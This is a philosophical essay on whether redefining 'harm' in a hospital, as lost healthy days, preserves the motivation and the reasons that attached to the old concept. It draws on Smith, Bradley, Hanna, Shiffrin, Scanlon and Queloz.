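Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) put this distinction at the centre of a dispute about how moral judgements motivate people. Internalists think that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, at least in rational people. Externalists think that it does so only if the person also has a suitable desire. Smith is an internalist, but his argument starts from something both sides accept. In an example from Bosco's *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (2025), someone sees no reason to support a bee charity until a volunteer explains the bee crisis. Once she judges that she ought to give, she also feels some pull to do so. Smith's argument against externalism then runs roughly as follows:

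1. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too.
2. If moral judgements motivate only with the help of a separate desire, some desire must explain this pattern.
3. Only a de dicto desire to do whatever is right could explain it, because a more specific desire would not keep pace with every change of mind.
4. Someone whose concern for honesty, or for her own children, derived from that desire would have a moral fetish.
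5. Good people have no such fetish.
6. So externalism is false.

For example, concern for the environment might explain the woman's gift to the bees, but not why her motivation also changes when an argument about taxes persuades her to vote for another party.

For the fourth premise, Smith borrows a phrase from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If the man needs to reflect that morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, applies the phrase to a drowning child. To decide whether to help, you need to know that the child is drowning and that you can help, but you don't need to know that helping would be good. By the same reasoning, the nurse could decide not to tell the brother without asking whether telling him would count as harm.

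### Replies to Smith

Most critics attack the fourth premise. According to a commentary by Wallace (2001), Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that externalists can credit good people with several independent concerns. Good people can care about fairness and other people's welfare for their own sake, and also want to be moral. A concern that begins with the wish to be moral can later motivate them without it. A nurse may have first kept confidences because her instructors told her it was right, and now keep them because she hates the thought of exposing a patient. Svavarsdóttir thinks a real moral fetishist would hold everybody to rigorous standards and treat the question "Why be moral?" as "irreverent and illegitimate" (quoted in Carbonell). By that test, the nurse who asks why she should care about the new definition is not a fetishist, but a committee that refused to hear her question might be.

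Zhang, in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, defends Smith with a different account of a fetish, as interest in something that doesn't deserve it. On this account, if bare rightness deserves no interest of its own, caring about it is fetishistic even in a good person who has other concerns as well. Carbonell thinks it may deserve some. If an act is wrong because we couldn't justify it to other people, as T. M. Scanlon holds, its wrongness may be a further reason against it, in addition to the injury it causes or the promise it breaks.

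Dreier denies the third premise instead. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, describes Dreier's alternative, on which a good person has a second-order desire, a desire to desire to do what she judges right. When David comes to judge that it is right to stop using chimps in medical research, this second-order desire gives him a desire to stop using them. The new desire needs no further support, so he doesn't merely want to stop so long as stopping is right. Zhang objects that rationality already requires such a second-order desire, because the desire makes a person's other desires more coherent, and that Dreier's view is therefore a form of internalism. Even if Zhang is right, on Dreier's model a concern can still begin with a moral judgement and then outlast it.

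Carbonell argues that de re and de dicto motivation complement each other, particularly when someone has just changed her mind. A driver who used to drive on too little sleep, and now judges this wrong, may still feel like driving home. Her wish to do what is right can stop her until she cares directly about the danger. Carbonell also describes a committed watercolour painter who concludes that morality requires him to give up his art. His desire to paint won't disappear immediately, and Carbonell thinks it shouldn't, because its persistence is part of what made it a commitment.

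In *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, Ron Aboodi gives a further reason to think that good people must have de dicto motivation, the desire to act on the moral truth, whatever it turns out to be. They should sometimes reconsider even those moral beliefs that they don't derive from any others, such as the belief that loyalty matters in itself. Someone who cares directly about loyalty and nothing more general has little motive to ask whether she is right to. In *One Thought Too Few*, Aboodi (2017) adds that a person without de dicto motivation is badly placed when she ought to be uncertain about her basic values and the answer matters morally. But in *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, he allows that this motivation can be less virtuous than the alternatives, for instance where an attachment to one's spouse should move one directly.

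The fourth premise still looks plausible for a person whose only concern is to do whatever is right, but it is weak as a claim about everyone who has that concern.

### What the nurse does after the redefinition

Smith and his critics discuss people who change their minds about what is right, but the committee's memorandum hasn't changed the nurse's mind about anything. She used to say telling the brother would harm the patient. Now she says it wouldn't, and both statements can be true, because "harm" expresses a different concept in each. So we can't predict from the pattern Smith started with whether her motivation will change. That depends on which of several things she originally wanted.

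Suppose that, besides the brother's question and the request for cake, she learns from the incident log that elderly patients lose many healthy days to needless bed rest, which she had always thought of as a kindness.

| What the nurse wants | The brother asks about the diagnosis | The diabetic patient asks for cake | The log shows what bed rest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid whatever the hospital counts as "harm" | She has no motive to keep quiet | She is reluctant to bring it | She gets patients out of bed |
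| To avoid harm, as she has always understood it | She keeps quiet | She brings it | She gets patients out of bed, once she sees that resting sets them back |
| That her patients keep their privacy, their comfort and their small pleasures | She keeps quiet | She brings it | She may go on letting them rest |

The first two desires are both de dicto, since each is a desire to avoid harm under that description. Only the first leads her to follow the word to its new extension. In the second, the description expresses her old concept, so the committee's memorandum can't change what she has wanted all along. A de dicto desire therefore motivates someone to follow a revised concept only if she lets other people decide what the description covers.

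People often do this, and often sensibly. Bosco's example is Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy vegetables are good for most people but risky for someone on the blood thinner warfarin, and nobody expects Haley to care directly about every such detail. Bosco concludes that de dicto motivation needn't be a vice when it concerns health, and so perhaps not in morality either. But Haley's policy works only as long as her experts are reporting on health. If they redefined "healthy" as "low in fat" to simplify their leaflets, her shopping would change just as it would if they had discovered something about health, and she might never notice the difference. A trainee who learns about harm mainly from the manual is in the same position.

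The nurse with only de re concerns is safe from this mistake, but the bed rest example shows the disadvantage of having only those concerns. A revision can draw attention to something that people had good reason to care about but didn't, and she may be the last on the ward to respond.

Most nurses presumably have all three desires in some proportion, so the memorandum will leave them with conflicting motives. Dreier's model suggests that a nurse's concern for privacy may have begun with a wish to avoid harm, but if it now stands on its own, taking betrayed confidences out of the definition doesn't remove it. The new definition may also give her a concern about healthy days, so for a while she would both keep the secret and worry about the cake. The old concern might not disappear until the present staff retire.

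The committee could regard her reluctance to talk to the brother as a failure to adapt. Carbonell's example of the painter suggests a kinder view, that people who really cared about something don't stop caring when told to. But people can be just as stubborn about bad commitments, and those who resist a wider concept of marriage may care just as deeply about the narrow one.

The committee redefined "harm" but not "right", so if the nurse wants to do what is right, she can still ask whether it is right to tell the brother, even though telling him no longer counts as harm. Aboodi's argument is about people in roughly this situation, who have cause to doubt a value they had taken as basic. If someone redefined "right" too, and she deferred to that definition as well, her wish to do right could lead her to stop asking.

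### Concepts with a built-in response

On the picture so far, the nurse classifies an act as harm and a separate desire motivates her response. David Braddon-Mitchell, in a chapter of Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), suggests that some concepts motivate without a separate desire. Ordinarily, what a person does when she believes there is a possum nearby depends on what she wants. If she wants to watch possums, she stays put, and if she wants to eat one, she does something else. But someone could have a single mental state that both registers the possum and sends her running. Braddon-Mitchell calls this a reactive representation, and he calls the ability to form such states a reactive concept.

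His main example is the concept that goes with a racist slur. Someone who has this concept feels fear and dislike as soon as she applies it to people, even if she doesn't also believe that they are lazy or dangerous. Braddon-Mitchell says that whether anyone has reactive concepts is an empirical question, and he argues only that they would explain a good deal.

Braddon-Mitchell has for years asked his students about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and rebuilds it elsewhere. In classes of about 400, roughly 40 per cent lean towards the view that a person survives if her psychology continues, and 45 per cent towards the view that her body must continue. He then set aside the students who believed in souls, or who thought for some other reason that there was a deep fact at issue. The rest split about evenly. They agreed about everything the machine does and understood both definitions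 of "survival", yet half would happily travel and half thought that travelling meant death. Braddon-Mitchell suggests that the two groups have different reactive concepts of survival. A difference in what the students want might explain the split nearly as well, but on either account, learning the other side's definition doesn't change what a student is willing to do.

This makes it hard to revise a reactive concept by explaining the new one. If I tell you that a triangle is a plane figure with three sides, you have the concept of a triangle. But if I explain the racist's concept to you, you learn that it exists and what it does to people who have it, without beginning to feel the fear. Now suppose that the nurse's old concept of harm is reactive, so that she recoils from an act as soon as she sees it as harmful. She learns from the memorandum to sort incidents by healthy days lost, but she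 doesn't come to recoil from lost days, and she still recoils from a patient's humiliation.

The committee's best hope of changing the nurse's response is to use the word "harm". Braddon-Mitchell thinks words are the main way engineers can influence people's concepts, short of surgery. He expects that someone asked to look out for people described by the slur would be more likely to react with fear than someone given a neutral name for them. If supervisors say "harm" often enough while pointing at lost days, the nurse may come to recoil from lost days. Or the word may keep calling up her old concept, and she will keep filling in the form wrongly. Braddon-Mitchell concedes that the link between words and concepts isn't entirely reliable, since a committed racist may react the same way to any name. An engineer who changes only what a reactive concept applies to therefore can't assume that the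 response will transfer to the new cases, and has to watch what people do.

If the reaction does carry over, that is hardly reassuring, because it bypasses the desires that the nurse could examine. She may flinch at the cake without having considered whether an hour of a man's life warrants that reaction.

Braddon-Mitchell also allows for the opposite change, in which the response disappears but the belief remains. A person might still notice possums but no longer run from them. Psychologists have looked for a similar but milder change in how people respond to concepts of harm.

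### Broader concepts of harm

According to *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, "bullying" in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, directed at someone with less power. People now also use the word for conduct between adults, single incidents and unintended slights. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls such broadening concept creep. A concept creeps horizontally when people extend it to new kinds of case, such as bullying at work, and vertically when they extend it to milder ones. The hospital's treatment of birthday cake as harm would be a rather extreme case of vertical creep.

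Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, tested whether learning about milder examples of a harm makes people see it as less serious. They ran five studies, two on workplace bullying, two on trauma and one on sexual harassment, with 1,819 American participants recruited through MTurk and Prolific. The researchers varied whether participants learned about marginal examples of the concept, severe and typical ones, or a mixture. In all five studies, the results supported the prediction that people who learned about marginal examples would see the harm as less serious than people who learned about severe ones. The researchers also predicted that adding marginal examples to severe ones would lower perceived seriousness disproportionately, but the results did not consistently support this. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects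 but not their size, so it doesn't show whether "harm" would lose a little of its force on the wards or most of it.

These results complicate the idea that motivation simply follows a word when the word is extended to new things. The trainee who feels the old alarm about cake may not feel it for long. If cakes fill the log, she may start to take "harm" less seriously, and this could conceivably affect how she responds to a broken hip. The experiments don't show that last effect, because they concern how serious the harm associated with a concept appears, not how quickly anyone helps a patient. A real log would also contain both hips and cakes, and with such mixtures the predicted extra loss of seriousness did not reliably appear.

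Yang (2025), in *When Stories Downplay Harm*, comes closer to measuring conduct. In an online experiment with 809 participants, Yang varied whether a story trivialised bullying, how vivid the narrative was, and whether the bullying took place at school or at work. In the workplace stories, trivialising led people to judge the bullying less severe for its victims, and that judgement affected their intention to help. In the school stories, trivialising affected neither perceived severity nor intention to help. The experiment is related to Dakin and colleagues' work but does not replicate it, because Yang changed how a story presents bullying, not how many things count as bullying.

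By contrast, an earlier paper, *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, reports weak to moderate correlations between broader concepts of harm and greater concern for other people. This needn't conflict with the experiments, because the scale compares people who already differ. Compassionate people may broaden their concepts because they care, while a milder set of examples could still lower anyone's estimate of how serious the harm is.

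None of these studies could show which reasons people have. Participants who rated workplace bullying as less serious after learning about mild cases may have been right about the mild cases. But an employee whose manager has tormented him for a year is no better off because other people now call one curt email bullying too. The ratings measure how serious people think a kind of harm is, and larger samples would only measure this more precisely. Judging whether the raters are right requires considering what happens to the victims.

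### Being moved and having a reason

Wallace's commentary helps to explain why the nurse's motivation is a poor guide to her reasons. Svavarsdóttir imagined a man, Patrick, who makes competent moral judgements but shows no sign of caring about them. Wallace distinguishes two versions of Patrick. The first accepts that he is morally obliged to help persecuted strangers, and that this is a strong reason to help them, but feels no inclination to do it, perhaps because he is depressed. The second accepts the obligation but denies that it counts in favour of doing anything. Wallace regards only the first as irrational, since he fails to respond to a reason he acknowledges. The second may still be overlooking a reason, and Wallace compares him to someone in mid-career who sees no reason to save for retirement but may have one.

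After ten years under the new definition, the nurse might tell the brother the diagnosis without a qualm. She might be exhausted, like the first Patrick, or she might have stopped thinking that keeping a patient's confidence matters, like the second. But if the patient's wish to keep the diagnosis from his family gave her a reason not to tell him before, neither her exhaustion nor her change of outlook has removed it.

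Her unease about the cake is no better as evidence than the trainee's alarm, since both may come only from the emotive force that a familiar word keeps after somebody has redefined it.

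## Which reasons against harming survive a new definition of harm

An orderly who has read the committee's memorandum might reason about the diabetic patient's cake as follows:

1. There is strong reason not to harm patients.
2. Bringing this patient cake would harm him, because it would cost him an hour of healthy life.
3. So there is strong reason not to bring him the cake.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument equivocates between two senses of "harm". People had grounds for accepting the claim about strong reason in the old sense, but the claim about the cake is true only in the new one. The orderly can avoid the equivocation by using the new sense throughout, but then he starts from the claim that there is strong reason not to cause a patient any measurable loss of healthy life, which nobody has defended.

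To repair the argument, he needs the premise that there is strong reason not to do anything that counts as harm in the new sense. The committee can't make this premise true by definition, because it redefined "harm" but not "reason."

The corresponding argument about the diagnosis is worse. Suppose the orderly says that there is strong reason not to harm patients, that telling the brother the diagnosis wouldn't harm the patient, and that there is therefore no strong reason not to tell him. This would be invalid even if "harm" had never changed its meaning, since there can be strong reasons against acts that harm nobody. For the argument to be valid, the orderly would have to assume that there is strong reason against an act only if it harms someone in the new sense.

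Few people would grant either assumption for a definition as crude as the committee's. Philosophers have proposed much better ones, mostly as analyses of the concept people already have rather than revisions of it. But a hospital could adopt any of these analyses as its official definition, and it would then need a bridging premise for that definition too.

### Being worse off than one would otherwise have been

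On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this more exactly as the view that an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of the event. The closest such world is the one most like ours, so the comparison is with what would have happened without the event.

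The hospital's definition is a narrower version of the philosophers' account. Both compare what happens to a patient with what would otherwise have happened, but the philosophers' account includes everything that makes a life go better or worse, not just healthy days. On this account, if the patient's family make him miserable once they know his diagnosis, the disclosure harms him. If the cake gives the diabetic patient more than the hour was worth to him, it doesn't harm him. So a committee that adopted this account would get both of its awkward cases more or less right.

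It would get others wrong. Suppose two men wait to break a debtor's arm, and the first one breaks it. If he hadn't, the second would have broken it at the same moment and just as painfully. Philosophers call this a preemption case, because one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. The debtor would have been no better off without the first man's blow, so on the counterfactual comparative account that blow didn't harm him. Yet the first man seems to have had as strong a reason not to strike as if he had come alone. If he did, there can be the usual strong reason against an act that the definition doesn't count as harm. Someone who thinks that only differences in outcome matter might deny that he had such a reason, but that is a view about reasons, and citing the definition wouldn't support it.

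In Ben Bradley's own example, which involves no attacker, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Hanna replies by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because it is invasive, though it benefits the patient overall. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it hurts, and also because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future. The second reason draws on Neil Feit's idea of plural harm, on which several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* objects that in the cases that prompted this idea, the group doesn't make anyone worse off either. We can still call the group harmful, but only by giving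 up the view that harming someone essentially means making a difference for the worse.

Even if Hanna's reply succeeds, it doesn't supply a bridging premise. By Hanna's calculation, the pain that the first attacker prevents by acting before the second offsets the pain the first attacker causes. So the attacker and the surgeon both do something that is harmful in one respect but not overall. The definition doesn't explain why the attacker had strong reason to stop and the surgeon didn't.

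Another of Bradley's cases, adapted from Alastair Norcross, led Hanna to change the account. Knight loses his temper with Phil, a philosopher, and chokes him. Anger management classes have taught Knight some restraint, and if he hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. On the original account, the choking therefore benefits Phil. Hanna accepts this result if Knight couldn't control himself any better. If Knight acted freely, Hanna compares the choking with what would have happened if Knight hadn't tried to hurt Phil at all, and on that comparison the choking harms him. Hanna defends the change by pointing out that Phil has good reason to prefer not to have been choked, whatever Knight would otherwise have done. That seems right, but it means that Hanna is adjusting the definition to fit a judgement about reasons, whereas the orderly hoped to derive a reason from a definition. The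 change also doesn't affect the alley case, where the alternative attacker is a different person.

### When the definition includes too much

Bradley's best-known case raises the opposite problem. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. If Batman would otherwise have handed them over, Robin is worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, since Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. Even if we call it harm, the usual strong reason against harming people seems to be missing, because people are allowed to change their minds about presents.

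Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin slightly. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by depriving him of the clubs. But the Joker did this only by getting Batman to change his mind, so if the Joker's interference harmed Robin, Batman's change of mind did too.

Suppose Batman was about to give Robin a large sum of money but changed his mind. On the counterfactual comparative account, changing his mind was a serious harm. Hanna says the harm was serious in size, but that it doesn't follow that Batman had a very strong reason not to change his mind. The account is about what makes events harmful, not how strong the reasons against them are. The "Strong View", as Hanna calls it, is that we have strong, perhaps overriding, reasons to avoid harming people and to prevent harm. He thinks his account conflicts with the Strong View in some cases, and suggests that the Strong View may be false.

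This is a reasonable way to defend an account of harm, but it gives up the bridging premise. In *Bad Things*, Feit defends the same account and also questions whether there are strong reasons against harming as such. Anna Folland argues in *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) that his earlier defence along these lines fails. Her thesis *Harm* (2025), which includes the paper, adds that the cases Feit relies on are not counterexamples to the common view of harm's importance. If Folland is right, the counterfactual comparative account has a more serious problem than its defenders admit. But a hospital that adopts the account can't assume that its old rule is as strong as before if Feit is right.

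Perhaps the hospital could settle for a weaker premise. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg consider the premise that if one of your options would harm you and another wouldn't, you have at least some self-interested reason to prefer the one that wouldn't. This seems hard to deny, but they use a case from Erik Carlson to show that the counterfactual comparative account violates it. Batman can press any of four buttons. Suppose the first would leave him with a well-being of 100, the second with 90, the third with 10 and the fourth with 0. If he presses the second, it will be true that he would otherwise have pressed the first, so pressing it harms him. If he presses the third, it will be true that he would otherwise have pressed the fourth, so pressing it doesn't harm him. The premise then implies that he has some self-interested reason to press the third button rather than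 the second, which he obviously doesn't, since he would end up with 10 instead of 90.

The buttons case is a stronger objection to this account than the golf clubs case because nobody can answer it by saying that harm matters less than we thought. Whether an act counts as harm on this account depends on what the agent would have done instead, and that can vary for reasons unrelated to how well the options turn out.

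### Bad states, and a child who would not otherwise have existed

Seana Shiffrin objects that the counterfactual comparative account doesn't capture why, other things being equal, our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them. On that account, harm and benefit are just movements in opposite directions on a single scale. She defends a non-comparative account instead, on which an event harms a person by causing them to be in a bad state, however they would otherwise have fared.

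This handles both earlier cases. The first man in the alley causes the debtor to have a broken arm, so he harms the debtor. Robin is not in a bad state without golf clubs, so Batman doesn't harm him.

The account also applies to people who would not exist without the act in question. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, uses the example of Jimmy, who has a painful, debilitating and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. Suppose his life is still worth living. If his parents had not conceived him, he would not have been better off, because he would not have existed. So on the counterfactual comparative account they didn't harm him. But many people think his parents had strong reason not to conceive him, at least if they knew about the condition and could have waited a few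 months and had a different child. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining this the non-identity problem. On the non-comparative account the explanation is easy, because the parents harmed Jimmy by causing him to be in a bad state.

But the explanation applies to all parents. Any child will have fevers and toothache and will sooner or later grieve for somebody, and none of this would have happened to her if her parents had not conceived her. If causing someone to be in a bad state always harms her, then having any child harms that child, and most people don't believe that all prospective parents have the usual strong reason not to have a child. The table compares the two accounts with what people tend to think about the reasons.

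| Act | Harm on the counterfactual comparative account? | Harm on the non-comparative account? | Does the usual strong reason seem present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the debtor's arm when a second man would have done it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the golf clubs meant for Robin | Yes | No | No |
| Conceiving Jimmy | No | Yes | Many think so |
| Conceiving a child with ordinary prospects | No | Yes | No |
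| Killing a healthy person painlessly | Yes | No, if bad states must be bad in themselves | Yes |

The example of the painless killing comes from Johansson and Risberg, who point out that being dead is not usually thought to be bad in itself, as pain is. Shiffrin, who connects harm with a person's autonomy, needn't define bad states so narrowly. But a broader definition also faces a difficulty. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2024) describes an exceptional athlete who takes a drug that lowers her abilities. If it leaves her as fit as an ordinary healthy adult, she is not in a bad state by any usual standard, but anyone who slipped the drug into her water bottle would have injured her.

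Philosophers disagree about whether the children are harmed. Gardner (2014) argues in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* that conceiving a child can harm it even if its life is well worth living, while David Boonin denies this. Johansson and Risberg discuss a boy who has a good life until he dies of a disease at ten, and think it may be best to suspend judgement about whether his mother harmed him by creating him. These philosophers don't disagree about what the boy's life was like. If a hospital's fertility clinic adopted the non-comparative account by memorandum and told couples that they therefore had strong reason not to conceive, it would repeat the orderly's mistake about the cake.

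### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

Such cases led Bradley to propose, in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), that the notion of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. He thought that harm was supposed to matter morally, and he wanted an account of it to fit our judgements about cases and identify something that all harms have in common. No existing account met his standards, and he called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble". He thought part of the problem was that we are readier to call an act harmful if we already think it wrong.

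As Johansson and Risberg read him, Bradley accepts that there are reasons against the things we call harm, but thinks moral theories should state those reasons in other terms. If the hospital took his advice, it would remove "harm" from the manual and tell staff not to cause pain, injure anyone or break confidences.

Johansson and Risberg reply that if our moral views distort our judgements about harm, this should encourage someone who wants a tidy account, because she can discount the judgements that conflict with it. They add that some of Bradley's objections are that an account counts too many things as harm, such as keeping the golf clubs. Adding further kinds of harm to the account would only make that problem worse, so these objections don't suggest that harm is a jumble of several things. They also argue that there are many ways to murder someone, and that this is a reason to keep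 the concept of murder, which picks out what poisoning someone and pushing him out of an aeroplane have in common.

Their own proposal is that to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being, and they don't define "adversely affect" further. The first man in the alley clearly adversely affects the debtor's well-being. Pressing the button that leaves Batman at 90 doesn't adversely affect his well-being, or at least it doesn't if pressing the button that leaves him at 10 doesn't. So their account doesn't violate the modest premise about reasons, and they leave open how strong those reasons are.

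But the analysis avoids the bad results by relying on judgements that people could already make. Johansson and Risberg concede that it is in some sense less informative than its rivals, and reply that the truth about harm may be less informative than philosophers hoped. That is a fair defence of an analysis, but it is not much use to a committee that wants comparable figures from its wards. It seems that the more closely a definition follows what people already count as harm, the safer it is to assume that the old reasons still apply, but the less the definition changes.

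Folland's thesis proposes a different analysis, on which, roughly, an event harms me if and only if it is fitting for me to disfavour it for my own sake. This comes closer to building the reasons against harming into the concept. But we can't work out whether the cake harms the patient by counting minutes, because we first need to know whether the lost hour makes it fitting for him to disfavour eating the cake. The analysis also concerns the attitudes that are fitting for the person harmed, so we still need an argument that the nurse has a strong reason not to harm him.

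Folland (2025) also answers Bradley directly in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*. Folland examines several claims, including that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds no good case for abandoning the concept. Folland's thesis makes a related point about John Stuart Mill's principle that we should be free to do as we like so long as we don't harm others. Folland thinks critics are wrong to assume that this principle is plausible only if somebody can supply an unproblematic analysis of harm. The hospital's old rule also worked tolerably well before anyone tried to define its central word.

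### Where the reasons come from

Bradley and his critics agree that a moral theory could drop the concept of harm without anyone losing the reasons against harming. T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of goodness helps explain how. Scanlon introduced it in *What We Owe to Each Other*, and restates and qualifies it in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons* (2023). On this account, calling something good means saying that it has other properties that give us reasons to choose it, admire it or respond favourably in some other way. The reasons come from those properties, not from the goodness itself. A carpenter has reason to pick a hammer because it has the right weight and a handle that won't give her blisters, and the fact that it is a good hammer doesn't give her another reason. Similarly, saying that something would be good for me means saying that I have reasons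 of a certain kind to want it. If I then counted its being good for me as a further reason, I would be counting those reasons twice.

Scanlon's buck-passing account is about goodness, but it extends naturally to harm. The reasons not to let a patient fall and break his hip are that it will hurt, that he will spend weeks in bed and that he may never trust the stairs again. Saying that the fall would harm him sums up these reasons without adding another. The nurse's reasons not to tell the brother are that the patient asked her not to and that he isn't ready for his family's questions. The memorandum changed none of these facts. The patient loses an hour because of the cake, which is a small reason against bringing it, but he would enjoy it, which is probably a larger reason in favour. On the buck-passing account, calling the cake "harm" leaves both reasons as they were, because relabelling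 neither creates nor destroys reasons.

Scanlon thinks that buck-passing has exceptions, where an evaluative property itself provides a reason. He says that a brave person typically responds to the danger and to what is at stake, not to the value of courage, but someone who keeps a friend's secret at some risk to herself may well be acting out of loyalty. He also allows that the injustice of a practice can itself be a reason to change it. Someone buying a present for a friend who does carpentry has a reason to buy a hammer because it is a good one, since he won't be using it himself. Similarly, Scanlon thinks that we can have reason to do something for another person because it would benefit him.

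The fact that an act would harm someone may sometimes be a reason in its own right. Suppose a trusted colleague tells a nurse that a certain visitor would harm her patient, but has no time to say how. The nurse seems to have a reason to keep the visitor out, although she doesn't know what he would do.

This exception doesn't help the committee. The nurse has her reason because the visit would have the property that the old concept ascribed, and it would still have that property if the hospital used the word "harm" for something else. The memorandum would only make her colleague's warning harder to interpret, because she would have to ask which sense he meant. So the claim that relabelling doesn't change reasons doesn't require the whole buck-passing account, only that reasons consist in what acts are like and not in what people call them.

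The buck-passing account is more useful for checking a bridging premise. One can go through the new cases and ask what would happen to the people in them, rather than ask whether everything under a new definition warrants the old concern. Needless bed rest warrants that concern because it weakens patients, but the cake does not. Since the new definition covers both, no single premise about everything it covers is likely to be true.

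### Reasons that depend on a shared concept

Some reasons seem to exist only because people share a concept, and they are the most serious difficulty for this view. Suppose the hospital's admission form says, "We will not harm you." A patient who signed it last year and the hospital both understood "harm" in the old sense, so the memorandum can't change what the hospital promised him. But a patient who arrives next year may read the new definition before she signs. The hospital has then promised not to cause her any avoidable loss of healthy life, and it breaks that promise if somebody brings her cake. This reason not to bring her cake would not exist if the committee had kept the old definition.

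Legal duties can depend on a definition even more directly. According to the handout on Shiffrin, people tend to think someone should be entitled to seek compensation if and only if she has suffered harm. If a legislature enacted this rule and defined harm as the hospital does, a patient whose diagnosis had leaked would have no claim, while the diabetic patient could sue over one hour. As Foot argues about etiquette, a law can apply to someone without giving her a reason to obey it. But most of us think a hospital usually has reason to obey the law, and the definition of "harm" would change what this law required.

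Rights are harder to assess. Part of a patient's right to confidentiality may depend on a practice that doctors and patients know about and rely on. If the practice changed slowly and openly, until no patient expected secrecy about some minor matter, later patients might really have a weaker claim to keeping that matter secret.

A defender of buck-passing can answer that these cases involve more than relabelling. If the committee wrote its new definition but told nobody, no patient would have received a new promise and no court would have a new rule to apply. The reasons change when people use the new concept to make commitments and form expectations, and those commitments and expectations are underlying features of the situation. Scanlon's account of loyalty is compatible with this, because he holds that reasons of loyalty depend on the relationship between the people concerned.

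I think this answer is right, though it leaves the committee more power than the slogan about relabelling suggests. A new definition that everyone concerned knows and accepts can create new reasons, but these aren't the old reasons carried over. The new reason not to give the patient cake is that the hospital promised not to, and she can release it from that promise, as she presumably does when she asks for a slice. An agreed definition also couldn't remove the reason not to break her hip, because the pain counts against breaking it with or without an agreement.

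Confidentiality is an intermediate case. If next year's patients accept a hospital that keeps less information private, the staff may owe them less confidentiality. But the patient with the inquisitive brother never agreed to that, and neither he nor the nurse was thinking about healthy days when he asked her to keep his diagnosis private.

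## Whether a revised concept can earn authority by serving our concerns

If everyone at the hospital accepted the new definition of harm, their promises and expectations would give the staff some new reasons. But the nurse hasn't accepted it yet, so the committee still has to show her why she should think in terms of healthy days. Queloz calls this the authority problem.

Queloz treats keeping to the subject as only a proxy for serving people's concerns, meaning the needs, interests, desires, projects and aims that a concept can help to satisfy. On this view, it isn't enough for the committee to reply that its definition is still a definition of harm. Sometimes the concern is to have a question answered, as when the patient asks whether the nurse's disclosure harmed him. The revised concept then has to keep to the subject, although that alone won't make the answer help him. But a patient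 who only wants her diagnosis kept from her family doesn't mind which concept the staff use, as long as it leads them to keep quiet.

### The appeal of a more exact concept

The new definition's obvious advantage is its exactness. Kevin Scharp, whom Queloz discusses, recommends exactness to philosophers in general. Scharp first proposed replacing the concept of truth, which he considers inconsistent, with two consistent concepts, but only where avoiding paradox matters most. He later suggested that philosophers should treat their theories as measurement systems and put messy everyday judgements, such as those about justice, into terms as orderly as those for length and weight. The hospital has done roughly the same with judgements about harm.

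Queloz does not object to the restricted proposal about truth, since logicians already want consistency. Elsewhere, people need a reason to want it. Queloz's objection about infanticide applies to Michael Tooley's attempt to sharpen the concept of a person. Köhler and Veluwenkamp say that greater consistency gives people some reason to adopt such a concept, but that people have a much stronger reason not to use one that permits infanticide. On either view, the committee must do more than show that its figures are exact.

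A vaguer concept may serve people better. Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, reports that the US Congress once found a disability programme worked better with a less precise definition of disability, because junior officials, who knew the cases best, could then do justice to people whom the precise definition had excluded. Queloz also recounts Herbert Marcuse's criticism of the sociologists who studied the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory. When workers complained that conditions were dangerous and unsanitary, the sociologists would restate the complaint as a report that on a certain occasion there was some dirt in the washbowl. A manager could deal with that by sending for a cleaner, but it was no longer what the workers were complaining about. Similarly, when a patient says that the staff treat her like furniture, the hospital may record a loss of zero days.

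### Dworkin and Williams on liberty

Liberty and equality seem to conflict, because beyond a certain point a government can make people more equal only by interfering with what some of them want to do. Isaiah Berlin thought we could never entirely remove such conflicts. Ronald Dworkin replied that whether the two conflict depends on what we mean by liberty. If it means freedom to do whatever one wants without interference, it conflicts with equality. Dworkin proposed that it should mean "that part of your freedom that government would do wrong to constrain", and that everyone should have an equal right to it.

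Suppose a fair law forbids a man to build a house on his field because his village needs the water under it. He has lost some freedom, but the government has not wronged him, so on Dworkin's definition he has lost no liberty.

Dworkin had two reasons for preferring definitions of liberty and equality under which the two do not conflict. A government whose values conflict will sometimes wrong some of its citizens whatever it does, and better definitions might prevent this. He also thought it was valuable in itself for our concepts to fit together. Anyone who insisted that liberty and equality conflict would have to show that the definitions producing the conflict were the right ones.

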